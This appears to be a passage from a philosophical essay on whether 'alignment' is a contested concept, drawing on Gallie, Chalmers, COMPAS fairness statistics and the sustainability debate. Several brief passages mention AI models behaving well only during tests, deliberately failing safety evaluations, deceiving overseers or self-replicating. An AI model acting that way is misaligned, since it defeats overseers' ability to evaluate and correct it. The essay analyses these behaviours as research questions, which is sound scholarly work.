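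The case against this is that Russell and MIRI were naming related projects. Both feared that a very capable machine would pursue the wrong objective, and MIRI was content to explain that fear in Russell's words. A commenter on *AI value alignment problem / AI goal alignment problem* wrote that Russell had "more or less agreed with MIRI" on many of the main issues for some time. Russell and MIRI differed over whether to concentrate on the machine's goals or on the results, as people who share a complex aim often do. MIRI also changed its own use of "aligned". By July 2016 it used the word as shorthand for "aligned with the interests of the operators", and later for something closer to "aimable". It would be odd to conclude that MIRI had taken up a new subject each time.

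The case for a single concept is stronger, although it depends on a shared problem rather than a shared example of success. Alignment is more like what Waldron called a solution-concept than a championship modelled on a famous team. It fails condition VI if the condition requires an achievement that every user acknowledges. If a loose tradition is enough, as Gallie allowed for democracy, alignment meets the condition among people who took their problem from Wiener and Russell, including MIRI, Christiano and many developers, but not across AI ethics and AI safety as a whole.

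### Whether the rivals improve each other's work

To show that competition improves alignment, we would need cases in which one group's criticism led a rival to change its methods. The change would have to improve AI systems in a way both groups could recognise, and it should be one the rival probably would not have made otherwise.

Critics are more likely to have this effect if the groups pay attention to each other. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 AI safety keywords and 102 AI ethics keywords, then had a language model remove papers that were not really about either field, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They classed a paper as purely safety or purely ethics if all its matching keywords came from one list. Only 9.5% of papers matched keywords from both.

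Roytburg and Miller studied who wrote papers together, although Jha and colleagues describe their work as a study of citations. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same category. A chain of up to five collaborations connected 16.9% of the possible pairs of safety and ethics authors, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random.

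Some of their other results are less striking. They stress that the best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the two communities, but the figure was still 86.4% with shuffled labels, so most of this concentration is unrelated to the division between safety and ethics. Of the authors with two or more papers, 51% counted as mixed, which suggests that the communities share more vocabulary than the headline figure implies.

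Co-authorship is also a poor measure of whether rivals gain from competing in the way Gallie meant. The Speed Demons and the Sharpshooters never play on the same team, yet each improves by watching the other. Roytburg and Miller accept that they measured social and institutional separation, and that ideas may spread between people who never collaborate.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) provides more direct evidence by examining how AI ethics and safety papers treat each other's field. It uses four categories that *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) attributes to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh: disengagement, radical confrontation, compartmentalised coexistence and critical bridging. Disengagement accounted for 95.4% of papers, and 75% of ethics papers never referred to safety research. Among papers that did refer to the other field, 5.5% of ethics papers and 0.9% of safety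 papers confronted it directly. Most researchers in the two fields are therefore not competing with each other in a way that could improve their work.

AI safety has also not taken over much of the subject matter of AI ethics as it has grown. Silva and Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences, and found that safety rose from 0.5% of papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking ethics. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Part of this difference comes from the method, because the models had to put each paper in a single category and the definition of ethics already included discrimination. But the definitions do not explain why 94% of the safety papers relied on automated measurements.

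A few cases look more promising. For example, people who fear AI takeover have long worried about models treating a situation as a test, and Anthropic now publishes how often its models do this. Customers who don't fear takeover also benefit, because they need to know whether test results predict how a model will behave in use. However, Anthropic itself fears takeover, so it may have acted on its own beliefs rather than in response to a rival.

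Some companies' safety rules also address discrimination. Silva and Oduro report that most developers' frameworks for managing severe risks concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Nvidia's framework also covers "unlawful discrimination at scale", which triggers a review by an independent ethics committee, and Cohere's covers discriminatory results in ordinary use. These rules could be a response to critics from AI ethics, but Silva and Oduro do not trace their origins.

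Other improvements do not need a contest over the word "alignment". Jha and colleagues note that filtering a model's training data can reduce both social harms and the risk of takeover, with little loss of performance on the tasks developers care about. Two groups could develop this technique together while calling their work by different names. Christiano's dispute with Wei Dai did concern the word, but its clearest result was that Christiano adopted a new label, "intent alignment".

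The competition also has drawbacks. Roytburg and Miller describe a common complaint that attention to human extinction diverts money and talent from harms that people already suffer. They also describe the other side's complaint that demands for justice are often too vague for engineers to carry out. Such complaints could lead each side to improve its case or give each a reason to ignore the other.

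Condition VII requires only that competition is plausibly beneficial. For alignment, a benefit is plausible among the researchers and developers who read and answer each other, although no case clearly establishes one. The evidence counts against a benefit between AI ethics and AI safety as a whole, because most of the supposed rivals do not engage with each other enough to compete.

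## Whether clearer definitions would end the disputes

Alignment meets most of Gallie's conditions among some of the people who use the word, but a sceptic can offer a simpler explanation for their disputes, which is that they mean different things by "alignment" and nobody has made them define it. If so, the disputes should end once everyone adopts clearer definitions. Philosophers have a test for disputes of this kind, and AI researchers have proposed several ways to improve the vocabulary. The related dispute over fairness in machine learning also provides some evidence, because the definitions in that dispute did become exact.

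### Banning the word

The philosopher William James described a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. People disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. James answers that the man does if "going round" means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then to its right, behind it and to its left. Everyone agrees about how the man and the squirrel moved, so separating the two meanings ends the argument.

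Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression means. Since people often cannot say exactly what they mean by a word, he proposes a test that doesn't require them to:

1. Ban the disputed word, along with any obvious synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the parties still disagree about, where settling this disagreement would settle at least part of the original one.
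3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute was not wholly verbal, and the parties can argue about the new sentence instead. If there is none, the dispute was almost certainly about the word.

When each side has a definition, they can number the meanings. Suppose one philosopher defines freedom as the ability to do what one wants, and another defines it as the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. Chalmers would call these freedom-1 and freedom-2, and ask what the philosophers still disagree about. They might disagree about whether moral responsibility requires freedom-2, which would be a real dispute. If they agree about how valuable each kind of freedom is and what it makes possible, they have only been arguing about which kind should be called "freedom".

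Very basic words are an exception. A follower of Kant and a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, may disagree about whether an act is right. If we ban "right", "ought" and every other moral word, they can no longer state their disagreement, since they may agree about everything else. Chalmers thinks they still disagree about more than a word, but no simpler words can explain what is at issue. He calls such a dispute "bedrock". Few words give rise to bedrock disputes. If two people agree on every other fact about a vehicle but not on whether it is a car, they disagree only about the word "car".

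How people should respond to a dispute depends on whether it is merely verbal. Cohnitz (2020) observes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that the right response to a merely verbal philosophical dispute is to declare it over.

### Three disputes about alignment

In the earlier example, engineers have sealed a system with hostile goals inside an isolated computer, where it harmlessly answers mathematics questions. One researcher says the system is aligned because its effects are good, and another says it isn't because its goals are bad. If we ban the word "aligned", they agree that the system has bad goals and good effects. They may still disagree about whether it will stay sealed as it becomes more capable, which is a question of fact. If they agree about that too, they have no reason to continue arguing.

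The hospital chatbot that learns to tell patients from testers is a harder case. Developers want to know whether this training is progress in alignment. Without using the word "alignment", they can ask how much the training reduces false statements and how much it helps a model behave well only during tests. Jha and colleagues propose similar questions for experiments, such as whether models that understand their own situation better are also better at deliberately failing safety tests. They point out that nobody can state these questions while one word covers every ideal of alignment.

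How much these dangers matter depends on how likely an AI takeover is, which is a question of fact. Jha and colleagues infer that researchers who give takeover a low priority must find it implausible. But a researcher may think it quite likely and still work on biased medical software, because she believes that people who are suffering now should be helped first. That belief is a value judgment, so no estimate of the likelihood of takeover would remove it.

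The factual part may also take a long time to settle. Some critics dismiss research on takeover as speculation and contrast it with concrete harms. Jha and colleagues reply that the difference is one of degree, since anyone who predicts how an AI system will affect a society is also speculating. People with different standards of evidence can draw different conclusions from the same experiment.

In the third dispute, a gambler's assistant finds him the betting site he asked for. One person calls the assistant aligned because it did what he wanted, and another calls it misaligned because it harmed him. They may agree about what he asked for, what he wants and what he will lose, and still disagree about whether the assistant ought to have found the site. Their dispute is about values and depends on "ought", so it may be bedrock.

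Whether clearer definitions would end a dispute depends on who is arguing, as Chalmers stresses. An engineer might call an AI assistant aligned because it obeyed, yet think it should have refused. If she argues with someone who calls it misaligned because it should have refused, they disagree only about what "aligned" means.

| Dispute | Words | Facts | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sealed system aligned? | Whether "aligned" describes goals or effects | Whether the system will stay sealed | Perhaps none |
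| Is the chatbot's training progress in alignment? | Which ideal "alignment" names | How much the training helps models to scheme; how likely a takeover is | How much risk is acceptable for more accurate answers |
| Is the gambler's assistant aligned? | Whether "aligned" means obedient | What the man would want on reflection | Whether an assistant should respect a choice that harms the user |

Clearer definitions would end the first dispute, as the sceptic says, but they would not end the other two alone. Still, people can state everything important in all three without saying "aligned", so the word does not seem to be bedrock in Chalmers's sense. If two people agreed about how a system behaves, what it is likely to do and what it ought to do, any remaining disagreement about whether to call it aligned would be verbal.

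Gallie's theory is difficult to apply to alignment because the disputes that survive clearer definitions, though genuine, may be older disputes about risk, freedom and harm that happen to use a new word. Chalmers expects most philosophical terms to turn out this way. He recommends that people stop asking what meaning or belief "really is" and ask instead which roles they want it to play and what can play them. Usually different things will fill different roles, and it matters little which of them gets the name. Developers who followed this advice would ask separately what makes a system safe to deploy, useful to its owner and good for the public, without expecting one property to achieve all three.

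### Splitting the term

If "alignment" has several meanings, the simplest remedy is to give each meaning its own word. In *Alignment as Aimability or as Goalcraft?*, the pseudonymous blogger Roko proposed two. "Aimability" means creating AI systems that do what their creator, developer, owner or user intends, whether or not that is good. "Goalcraft" means creating goals for AI systems that we think will lead to the best outcomes. In Roko's earlier Twitter polls, people were fairly evenly split between two meanings of "alignment" similar to these.

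Roko's main complaint is that the ambiguity distorts research. Almost all technical work on alignment is about aimability, where a researcher can quickly improve a measurement and publish a paper. Because goalcraft has had no name, people can neglect it without noticing. Roko compares this to a single field called "Gud Car Studies" that covers both building engines and writing navigation software, even though someone can design a good engine without knowing where the driver wants to go.

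The comparison is imperfect. An engine works equally well on the road to any town, but Gabriel argued that a method for training AI may suit some moral theories better than others. The definition of aimability also leaves open whose intentions count. Suppose a shop's chatbot has instructions to recommend the shop's own products, and a customer asks it for the cheapest kettle on the market. The owner and the customer intend different things, so engineers cannot make the chatbot aimable without deciding which of them it should obey, which is a question of goalcraft.

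The new vocabulary separates two questions, but the dispute about values continues under the name "goalcraft", and Roko, who proposed the term, already had a side in it. Roko regards Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" as the founding work on the subject. This is the proposal that a superintelligent system should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Roko also hopes that a separate name will help one community choose the goals of future AI before its opponents do, and describes researchers in AI ethics as tainted by extremism.

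Christiano's change of label suggests what splitting the term can achieve. Once he had adopted "intent alignment", he and Wei Dai no longer had to argue about the word "alignment" itself. The new label could make it easier to see that they disagreed about which problems were urgent, but researchers would still have to decide how to divide their time.

Jha and colleagues trace their analysis to an earlier essay, *The problem with the word alignment* (Grietzer, 2024), which argued that the concept creates "bias and confusion". They would rather add adjectives to "alignment" than coin new nouns, and they ask anyone who writes about alignment to name the thing being aligned and the standard it has to meet. Researchers who worry about takeover, for example, study today's models because they have no superhuman system to study. Jha and colleagues suggest calling this work "preference alignment",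 and counting a model as aligned in this sense if it has something like preferences and these are desirable by some stated standard. A critic could then doubt that the model has preferences without attacking the whole concern about takeover.

They also want researchers to say where a harm comes from. Face recognition software may perform badly on dark-skinned people because its training data included too few of their faces. More representative data would correct this. But if the harm comes from how the police use the software, greater accuracy may make it worse. Jha and colleagues note that researchers had found racial bias in several systems, including IBM's, and that IBM had tested face recognition with the New York police.

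Jha and colleagues reject the idea that a single ideal unites all these senses, but take more seriously the objection that the ideals rarely conflict. They accept that every group could benefit from outside evaluations of AI models. But evaluators have to choose what to test, and checking whether a model can copy itself to other computers will not reassure someone concerned about racial bias.

### Vague or empty?

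A word with only one meaning can also cause disputes if it is vague. "Tall" has roughly one meaning, but no exact height at which it begins to apply. "Aligned" is vague in the same way. An assistant that refuses one harmless request in a million is still helpful, and one that refuses half of them is not, but nobody can say at what rate of refusal it stops being helpful.

Roel Dobbe, Thomas Krendl Gilbert and Yonatan Mintz (2021) examined this kind of vagueness in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*. They draw on three philosophical accounts of it, each of which suggests a different remedy. If a sharp boundary exists but we don't know where it is, developers need more information. If speakers have never settled how to use the word, they need a convention. If the options differ in ways that no common scale can capture, information and conventions will not be enough, and people have to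 decide what they are committed to. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz argue that mathematics alone cannot resolve the vagueness in debates about safe AI. They want the people a system affects to take part in decisions at each stage of its development.

Even industries with strict standards rely on value judgements. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, begin with a common definition from safety science, that a system is safe if it does not cause unacceptable risk of harm. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, and engineers can often estimate both. But no universal rule determines how much risk is acceptable, and Fearnley and Habli say that deciding this involves value judgements. Engineers have built safe aircraft and power stations with this definition, so a concept can be useful even if its definition contains an evaluative word. The definition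 worked for them partly because regulators, insurers and manufacturers in each industry had agreed on procedures for making the judgement.

A harsher diagnosis is that "alignment" means nothing in particular. In *The Empty Signifier Problem*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) borrow the political theorist Ernesto Laclau's idea of an "empty signifier", a term without a fixed meaning that unites people around an aim nobody objects to. Laclau distinguished it from a "floating" signifier, which takes its meaning from its context. An empty signifier has more to do with power, because different groups give it their own meanings, which helps maintain the existing order.

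Kirk and colleagues find that papers on language models appeal to "human values" or "what humans want" without saying which humans. This vagueness works only while the aim stays abstract. To train a model, somebody has to decide who will judge its answers and which qualities matter, and then write instructions for the judges. In one study, researchers asked people how far an edited answer improved on the original "in terms of alignment with human values" but did not define the phrase, so the judges had to decide what it meant. A few workers in the United States may in this way decide what it means for users everywhere. Kirk and colleagues want researchers to state their choices openly, and they offer a scheme for describing the datasets.

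The claim that "alignment" is an empty word is overstated. Even those who make it expect little disagreement about extreme cases, since almost anyone who judges a model's answers will assume that the model should not try to harm life or property. The word has content because it excludes a good deal, much as "democracy" excludes hereditary dictatorship even though people dispute what it includes.

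Their account is more convincing as a description of how some people use the word. A company that promises "alignment with human values" can gain support from people who would object to one another's interpretations, because each reader thinks of her own values. Gallie's theory does not cover this case, because his rival teams know that they have rivals, while these readers do not know that they disagree. A clear definition would start an argument among them.

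### Arguing about how to use the word

The diagnoses so far assume that people who mean different things by a word are not really disagreeing when they use it. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, reject this assumption. They discuss a story by the philosopher R. M. Hare, in which a missionary arrives on an island of cannibals. The missionary and the islanders both use "good" to praise people, but the missionary applies it to the meek and the islanders apply it to those who collect many scalps. (Plunkett and Sundell criticise the stereotype in the story.) Hare thought the two sides clearly disagree, and inferred that they must mean the same thing by "good".

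Plunkett and Sundell argue that people who use a word in different senses can still disagree, because each may be pressing for one use over the other. They call this a "metalinguistic negotiation". The speakers may not notice that they are arguing about a word, because neither says anything about the word itself. If someone says "A model that helps fraudsters isn't aligned", and a developer replies "Of course it is, it does exactly what its user asks", both statements may be true in the sense each speaker intends, but the two still disagree because each is recommending a different way to use "aligned".

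This helps explain how rival users of "alignment" can have a genuine dispute without an exemplar. Critics of Gallie asked how people could contest a single concept if they defined it differently. On Plunkett and Sundell's account, people do not need to share a concept in advance, only a word and a reason to care about how it is used. Alignment could therefore fail condition VI without its users being confused. Plunkett and Sundell do not claim that every evaluative dispute works this way. They argue only that their account is a strong candidate for explaining such disputes, and that we therefore cannot infer a shared meaning from disagreement alone.

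People have good reason to care how a word is used when its use has consequences. Chalmers accepts that disputes over "torture" and "terrorism" matter in politics, whatever distinctions a philosopher might draw, because the public's attitude to an act may depend on whether the word applies. Words in laws and contracts matter for a similar reason. Jha and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act refers to "alignment with human intent" without distinguishing the ideals of alignment. An auditor checking for alignment under such a law could test for racial bias or for the ability to self-replicate, which require very different methods. A company and its critics would then each have much to gain from winning the argument over what "alignment" means.

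However, people do not always want only to have their definition adopted. Suppose every researcher agreed to use "alignment" as broadly as Wei Dai wished, but continued to work only on Christiano's narrower problem. Dai would have gained almost nothing. Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, argues that negotiations over how to use a word are neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. The case of alignment supports her argument. Two editors could negotiate over "alignment" only to keep glossary entries short, and the gambler's family could dispute what his assistant should have done without having heard the word.

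### Designing a better concept

People who disagree about how to use a word can argue openly about which use would serve them best. Philosophers call this "conceptual engineering". Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) apply it to "AI safety" in *What Is AI Safety?*, and their argument illustrates what the method can and cannot achieve.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend what they call the Safety Conception, on which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Many researchers would accept this definition if asked. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that, in practice, researchers often treat the field as if it concerned only catastrophes that future systems might cause, or as if it were a branch of engineering. In philosophers' terms, the "manifest" concept, which people believe they are using, differs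 from the "operative" concept, which guides how they apply the word.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini judge the rival conceptions of AI safety by two tests: whether they explain why the field's typical research projects belong together, and whether they help to reduce the harms that AI causes. They argue that restricting the field to future catastrophes fails the first test, because most of its technical research consists of experiments on existing models, and the methods work for many kinds of harm. Language models produce both hate speech and instructions for making bombs because both occur in the text they learned from. Restricting the field to engineering would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent machines would have reasons to seek power.

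For the second purpose, Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three imaginary research communities. The first ranks projects purely by how much harm they are likely to prevent. The second considers only future catastrophes, and the third considers only projects that use engineering methods. They conclude that the first community would prevent the most harm, because it never ignores a promising project for being the wrong kind. If research on catastrophes deserves priority, this community will still give it priority.

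This comparison is too favourable to the Safety Conception. It depends on a broadly defined field ranking its projects correctly, but real fields also follow fashion, funding and what is easy to measure. A supporter of the narrower conception could reply that research on rare catastrophes needs a protected place because a general field would neglect it, much as a hospital keeps some beds for emergencies. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also suspect that research on catastrophes will not turn out to have more merit than other work. That is one of the main points in dispute, so readers who disagree have less reason to accept their concept.

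If the purpose is to reduce harm, people still have to decide what counts as harm and how to compare a small chance of extinction with a certainty of unfair loans. According to Harding and Kirk-Giannini, research on AI safety assumes that certain outcomes are harmful and that we can measure whether they occur, while work that challenges these assumptions often falls outside the field. They also exclude much work on power, legitimacy and justice for people whom AI has already harmed, and their definition is clear partly because it leaves out the most disputed questions.

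Proposals to improve the vocabulary can also conflict. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want research on social and catastrophic harms to appear in the same journals and conferences, and think AI companies should not have separate teams for ethics and safety. Jha and colleagues want major conferences to provide separate submission tracks and reviewers for different kinds of alignment. Both proposals aim at clarity, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect researchers to learn more from each other if they share an institution, while Jha and colleagues expect them to judge work better if they share an expertise. This disagreement is largely factual, so more careful definitions of "safety" and "alignment" would not settle it.

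Fearnley and Habli give a reason to be cautious about any such design. They argue that in discussions of AI, "safety" has expanded beyond physical injury, property and the environment to include systemic injustice, extinction risk, and milder harms to mental wellbeing. They attribute this mainly to changes in the technology, since AI, unlike a power station, can flatter a lonely person or spread prejudice. If they are right, a definition that fits today's AI systems may exclude harms that people will want it to cover in a few years.

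### When fairness became exact

The best test of whether clearer definitions would end disputes is the argument over COMPAS, a program used in Broward County, Florida, to estimate how likely defendants were to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, the program had rated 45% of Black people as higher risk, but only 23% of white people. ProPublica concluded that the program was biased. Northpointe, which developed it, replied that a higher-risk rating meant the same thing for both groups, because similar proportions of the Black and white defendants who received one went on to reoffend.

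Each side had an exact standard of fairness. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed how the standards are related in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). For any group of people whom a program sorts into high and low risk:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

- p is the base rate, the proportion of the group who reoffend.
- PPV is the positive predictive value, the proportion of people rated high risk who reoffend.
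- FPR is the false positive rate, the proportion of people who do not reoffend whom the program rates high risk.
- FNR is the false negative rate, the proportion of people who reoffend whom the program rates low risk.

Northpointe's standard requires both groups to have the same PPV, and ProPublica's requires them to have the same error rates, FPR and FNR. The equation follows from counting people. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the program correctly rates (1 − FNR) × pN of them as high risk. For each correct high rating there are (1 − PPV) / PPV mistaken ones. Multiplying the number of correct high ratings by this ratio gives the number of people wrongly rated high risk, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the FPR.

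Suppose the program has a positive predictive value of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2 for two groups of 1,000 people each, but half of Group A and a fifth of Group B reoffend.

| | Group A (p = 0.5) | Group B (p = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Correctly rated high risk | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly rated high risk | 100 | 40 |
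| False positive rate | 100 / 500 = 0.20 | 40 / 800 = 0.05 |

A high rating is equally reliable in both groups, and the program misses the same proportion of people who reoffend in each. But people who will not reoffend are four times as likely to receive a high rating in Group A as in Group B. The developers could reduce Group A's false positive rate to 0.05 and keep the PPV at 0.8, but the program would then miss 400 of the 500 people in Group A who reoffend. Or they could raise Group B's false positive rate to 0.20 and leave its FNR unchanged, but then half of the high ratings in Group B would be wrong.

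When the base rates differ, no program can meet both standards unless it never wrongly rates anyone as high risk. In the Broward County data, the base rates were about 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result at about the same time.

Exact definitions therefore settled much of the dispute. They showed that ProPublica and Northpointe could both be right about the numbers, and that no program that made mistakes could satisfy both sides while the base rates differed. Without the equation, a court might have spent years asking for such a program.

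Defining both standards exactly did not settle which one the court should use. A judge who relies on a rating may care most that it is equally reliable for everyone. A defendant who would not have reoffended may care more about her chance of being wrongly detained, and may object that this chance depends on what other members of her group do. The two standards can have separate names, as Chalmers would suggest, but each defendant receives only one rating, so the court still has to decide which mistakes it is more willing to make, and about whom.

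People also dispute matters that the equation takes as given. ProPublica counted new arrests and charges, not crimes, so if the police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, p is wrong for that group. Researchers could in principle measure this error. Other critics doubt that any comparison of error rates can capture fairness, or think that courts should not detain people based on predictions at all. Their objections concern the purpose of the program, and no choice among p, PPV, FPR and FNR would answer them.

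Definitions of alignment are unlikely to achieve more than this, and may achieve less. The standards of fairness became exact because researchers could count arrests and ratings, but they have no agreed way to measure what a model is "trying" to do or what its user "wants". No one has derived the conflicts between the ideals of alignment from an equation, either. Researchers would need experiments to find out whether a chatbot that makes fewer false statements must also become better at deceiving its overseers. If it need not, the developers of the hospital chatbot could satisfy both sides, which Northpointe could not do.

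## What the dispute over "sustainability" shows

Unlike the COMPAS dispute, which was between two exact standards of fairness, the dispute over "sustainable development" concerns a single vague definition that almost every government has accepted. It has lasted nearly 40 years, and in that time governments have also turned the term into numerical targets. The term's history therefore gives some idea of what would happen if everyone accepted one definition of "alignment", or one set of measurements.

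### A definition that governments could accept

The definition comes from *Our Common Future*, the 1987 report of the United Nations World Commission on Environment and Development, chaired by Gro Harlem Brundtland, then prime minister of Norway. In the chapter *Sustainable Development*, the commission called for development that "meets the needs of the present" and leaves future generations able to meet theirs. It gave "overriding priority" to the essential needs of the world's poor. It also recognised that there are limits on what the environment can provide, and that these limits depend on technology and on how people organise society.

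The commission did not say what counts as a need, or what to do when present and future needs conflict. A government that dams a river to bring electricity to poor villages can appeal to the definition, and so can people downstream who expect the dam to leave their grandchildren without fish. The commission wrote that "interpretations will vary", although it expected them to share some features.

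In his 1994 paper *Sustainable Development*, the economist Wilfred Beckerman objected that the concept confuses the technical characteristics of a path of development with a moral injunction to follow it. A country may be able to keep to a path for centuries without having a duty to choose it. Daly, Jacobs and Skolimowski replied in the same journal with *Discussion of Wilfred Beckerman's article 'Sustainable Development'* (1995). Michael Jacobs argued that sustainable development was never meant to be a purely economic term. He compared it to democracy, whose most famous definition, "government of the people, by the people, for the people", is just as short and vague.

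### Two levels of meaning

*Sustainable development as a contested concept* (Jacobs, 1999) developed this comparison by distinguishing two levels of meaning. The first is a core of ideas that most people accept: taking the environment into account in economic decisions, protecting it, caring about future generations, fairness among people alive now, quality of life and public participation. The second consists of rival views of how to put these ideas into practice, which philosophers would call conceptions of the concept. Jacobs regards disputes at the second level as the political arguments that the term exists to express, so he does not think a better definition would remove them.

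He finds four "faultlines" between the rival conceptions:

| Question | Conservative answer | Radical answer |
|---|---|---|
| How far should we protect the environment? | Where the benefits justify the cost | Enough to keep the economy within the environment's limits |
| What does fairness require? | Little redistribution between rich and poor countries | A large redistribution of the world's resources |
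| Who should take part? | Governments set the aims and the public helps to carry them out | The public also helps to set the aims |
| What does the term cover? | Mainly the environment | Quality of life in general |

The four questions are separate, but Jacobs observes that people who give the radical answer to one usually give it to the others.

Connelly (2007), in *Mapping Sustainable Development as a Contested Concept*, objects that there is no logical need to combine the ideas this way. Some conservationists have coerced local people, and even overridden their human rights, to protect wildlife. A programme that Jacobs himself wrote for the Fabian Society, a British socialist group, combined fairness with environmental protection but did not mention widespread public involvement.

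Connelly therefore replaces the single scale from conservative to radical with a triangle. Its corners stand for economic growth, environmental protection and social justice, each pursued without regard to the other two. A policy's position depends on how much weight it gives each aim. Sustainable development occupies a region around the centre, and people disagree about where the region ends. Connelly does not claim that anyone could measure these positions exactly, and he leaves public participation out of the triangle because it concerns how people pursue the aims.

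He tested the map on a respected local programme in northern England, whose publications gave balanced attention to all three aims. One official told him that the programme must not expand into social and economic issues, because it was a response to the global environmental crisis. Another cared more about building communities than about the environmental results. A third recalled colleagues who resisted including unemployment and disabled access among the indicators because they considered these "not sustainable development". All three officials passionately supported the ideal, so a scale that measured only the strength of their support would not have shown what they disagreed about.

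### Empty, or useful as cover?

Other critics think the term has no real content to dispute. Varley, McDonagh and Shortall, in *The Politics of Rural Sustainability*, quote Timothy Luke's remark that "intellectual emptiness" has clung to the term since the commission introduced it. Robinson (2004), in *Squaring the Circle*, discusses complaints that it is vague, attracts hypocrites and encourages delusions. Victor argues in *Recovering Sustainable Development* that groups as different as chemical companies, green architects and nuclear power operators have adopted the notion and subverted it for their own ends. Connelly gives the example of Monsanto, an agricultural company that said its products improved sustainability.

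The charge that "sustainability" is an empty word fits poorly with the charge that people use it hypocritically. A company gains by calling its products sustainable only if its customers think the word means something. People also reject sustainable development for different reasons, which they could hardly do if it had no content. Beckerman thought it a poor guide to economic policy, while "deep Green" thinkers reject it because it allows too much development.

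The charge of hypocrisy is harder to answer. Jacobs credits the term with creating an unprecedented political commitment to the environment, but calls that commitment "at least rhetorical". A government can gain approval by endorsing the core and then adopt whichever conception requires the least change.

### Forests and machinery

The first of Jacobs's faultlines is easiest to see in an example. Suppose that in one year a country fells forests worth 5% of its national income and does not replant them. It also invests 8% of its income in additional machinery, after replacing any machines that have worn out. Economists call the machines manufactured capital and the forests natural capital, because both are stocks that provide benefits over time. If M is the value of the manufactured capital and N the value of the natural capital, the changes over the year, as percentages of national income,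 are:

change in M = +8, change in N = −5

Weak sustainability requires only that the total, M + N, does not fall. The country passes because the total rises by 8 − 5 = 3. Strong sustainability requires the country to maintain M and N separately, so it fails because it lost forest, however many machines it buys.

Part of the original dispute was about words. Beckerman took strong sustainability to mean that no species may ever become extinct, however much the poor must give up to prevent it, and called it morally repugnant. The economist Herman Daly replied that this was "absurdly strong sustainability", which he also rejected. He said the important question was whether manufactured and natural capital are substitutes, so that more of one makes up for less of the other, or complements, which are useful only together. Weak sustainability assumes that they are substitutes, and strong sustainability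 that they are complements.

For production, this is a question of fact. Daly asks what good a sawmill is without a forest, or a fishing boat without fish. Many economic models assume otherwise. A common one is

Q = Kᵃ × Rᵇ × Lᶜ

where Q is output, K is manufactured capital, R is the flow of natural resources, L is labour, and the exponents are positive numbers that add up to 1. If a and b are equal, a country can halve R and keep output the same by doubling K. If it does this ten times, it uses less than a thousandth of the original resources and has 1,024 times as much machinery. Daly quotes the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen's objection that making the extra machinery would itself use up resources. More saws and carpenters do not enable anyone to build the same wooden house with half the timber.

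Another of Daly's arguments is weaker. He says that people would have had no reason to accumulate manufactured capital if natural capital were a near-perfect substitute for it. But they might have built machines because they could make machines faster than forests grow. Daly also admits that some substitution is possible, for example when better insulation saves fuel, although he thinks it soon reaches a limit. Researchers could investigate that limit separately for each thing a forest does, such as supplying timber or preventing floods.

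Even if they found that machines can do all of this, the dispute might continue. People who used to walk in the forest may say that no increase in income makes up for losing it. Jacobs defends their view by arguing that people need several kinds of goods to live well, and that more of one kind cannot replace another. He regards this belief as partly ethical and partly empirical. The opposing view is that welfare is a single quantity, to which forests and incomes both contribute.

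The two views also affect the figures, because someone has to decide what the forest is worth. If its value were 9% of national income instead of 5%, the country would fail even the weak test. Jacobs notes that a high enough price for nature would make the weak and strong tests agree in practice. Supporters of strong sustainability would still object to setting a price that a country could pay to escape the obligation.

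Even people who accept the strong test may disagree about how to weigh it against other duties. Beckerman imagined a choice between preserving every species of beetle and providing poor people with clean water. Jacobs said he would choose the water. He considers sustainability one moral principle among several, and does not expect it to contain a rule for settling conflicts with the others.

### Seventeen goals and 169 targets

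In 2015 the members of the United Nations adopted 17 Sustainable Development Goals, which cover poverty and inequality as well as the environment. *SDGs*, from the United Nations information centre UNRIC, explains that the Goals contain 169 targets, which countries intended to reach by 2030. Statisticians track progress with numerical indicators. A decade ago they had data for only half of these, but they now have some for nearly all, according to the United Nations' *With fewer than five years to 2030, a decisive final push*.

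In July 2026 the United Nations reported that, of the 139 targets for which it could identify a trend, 36% were on track or making moderate progress, 49% were advancing too slowly, and 15% had fallen below their 2015 level. In a rival assessment that sounds much worse, the Sustainable Development Solutions Network, a research network that the United Nations set up, expects the world to achieve only 16% of the targets by the deadline, according to the Daily Tribune's *Despite geopolitical headwinds and slow progress global commitment to SDGs holds strong* (2026).

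These figures need not conflict, because a target can make moderate progress and still be missed. The Express Tribune (2024) reported the United Nations' own headline that year, which was that 17% of targets were on track. The 2026 figure of 36% does not show that progress had doubled, because it includes targets that are making only moderate progress.

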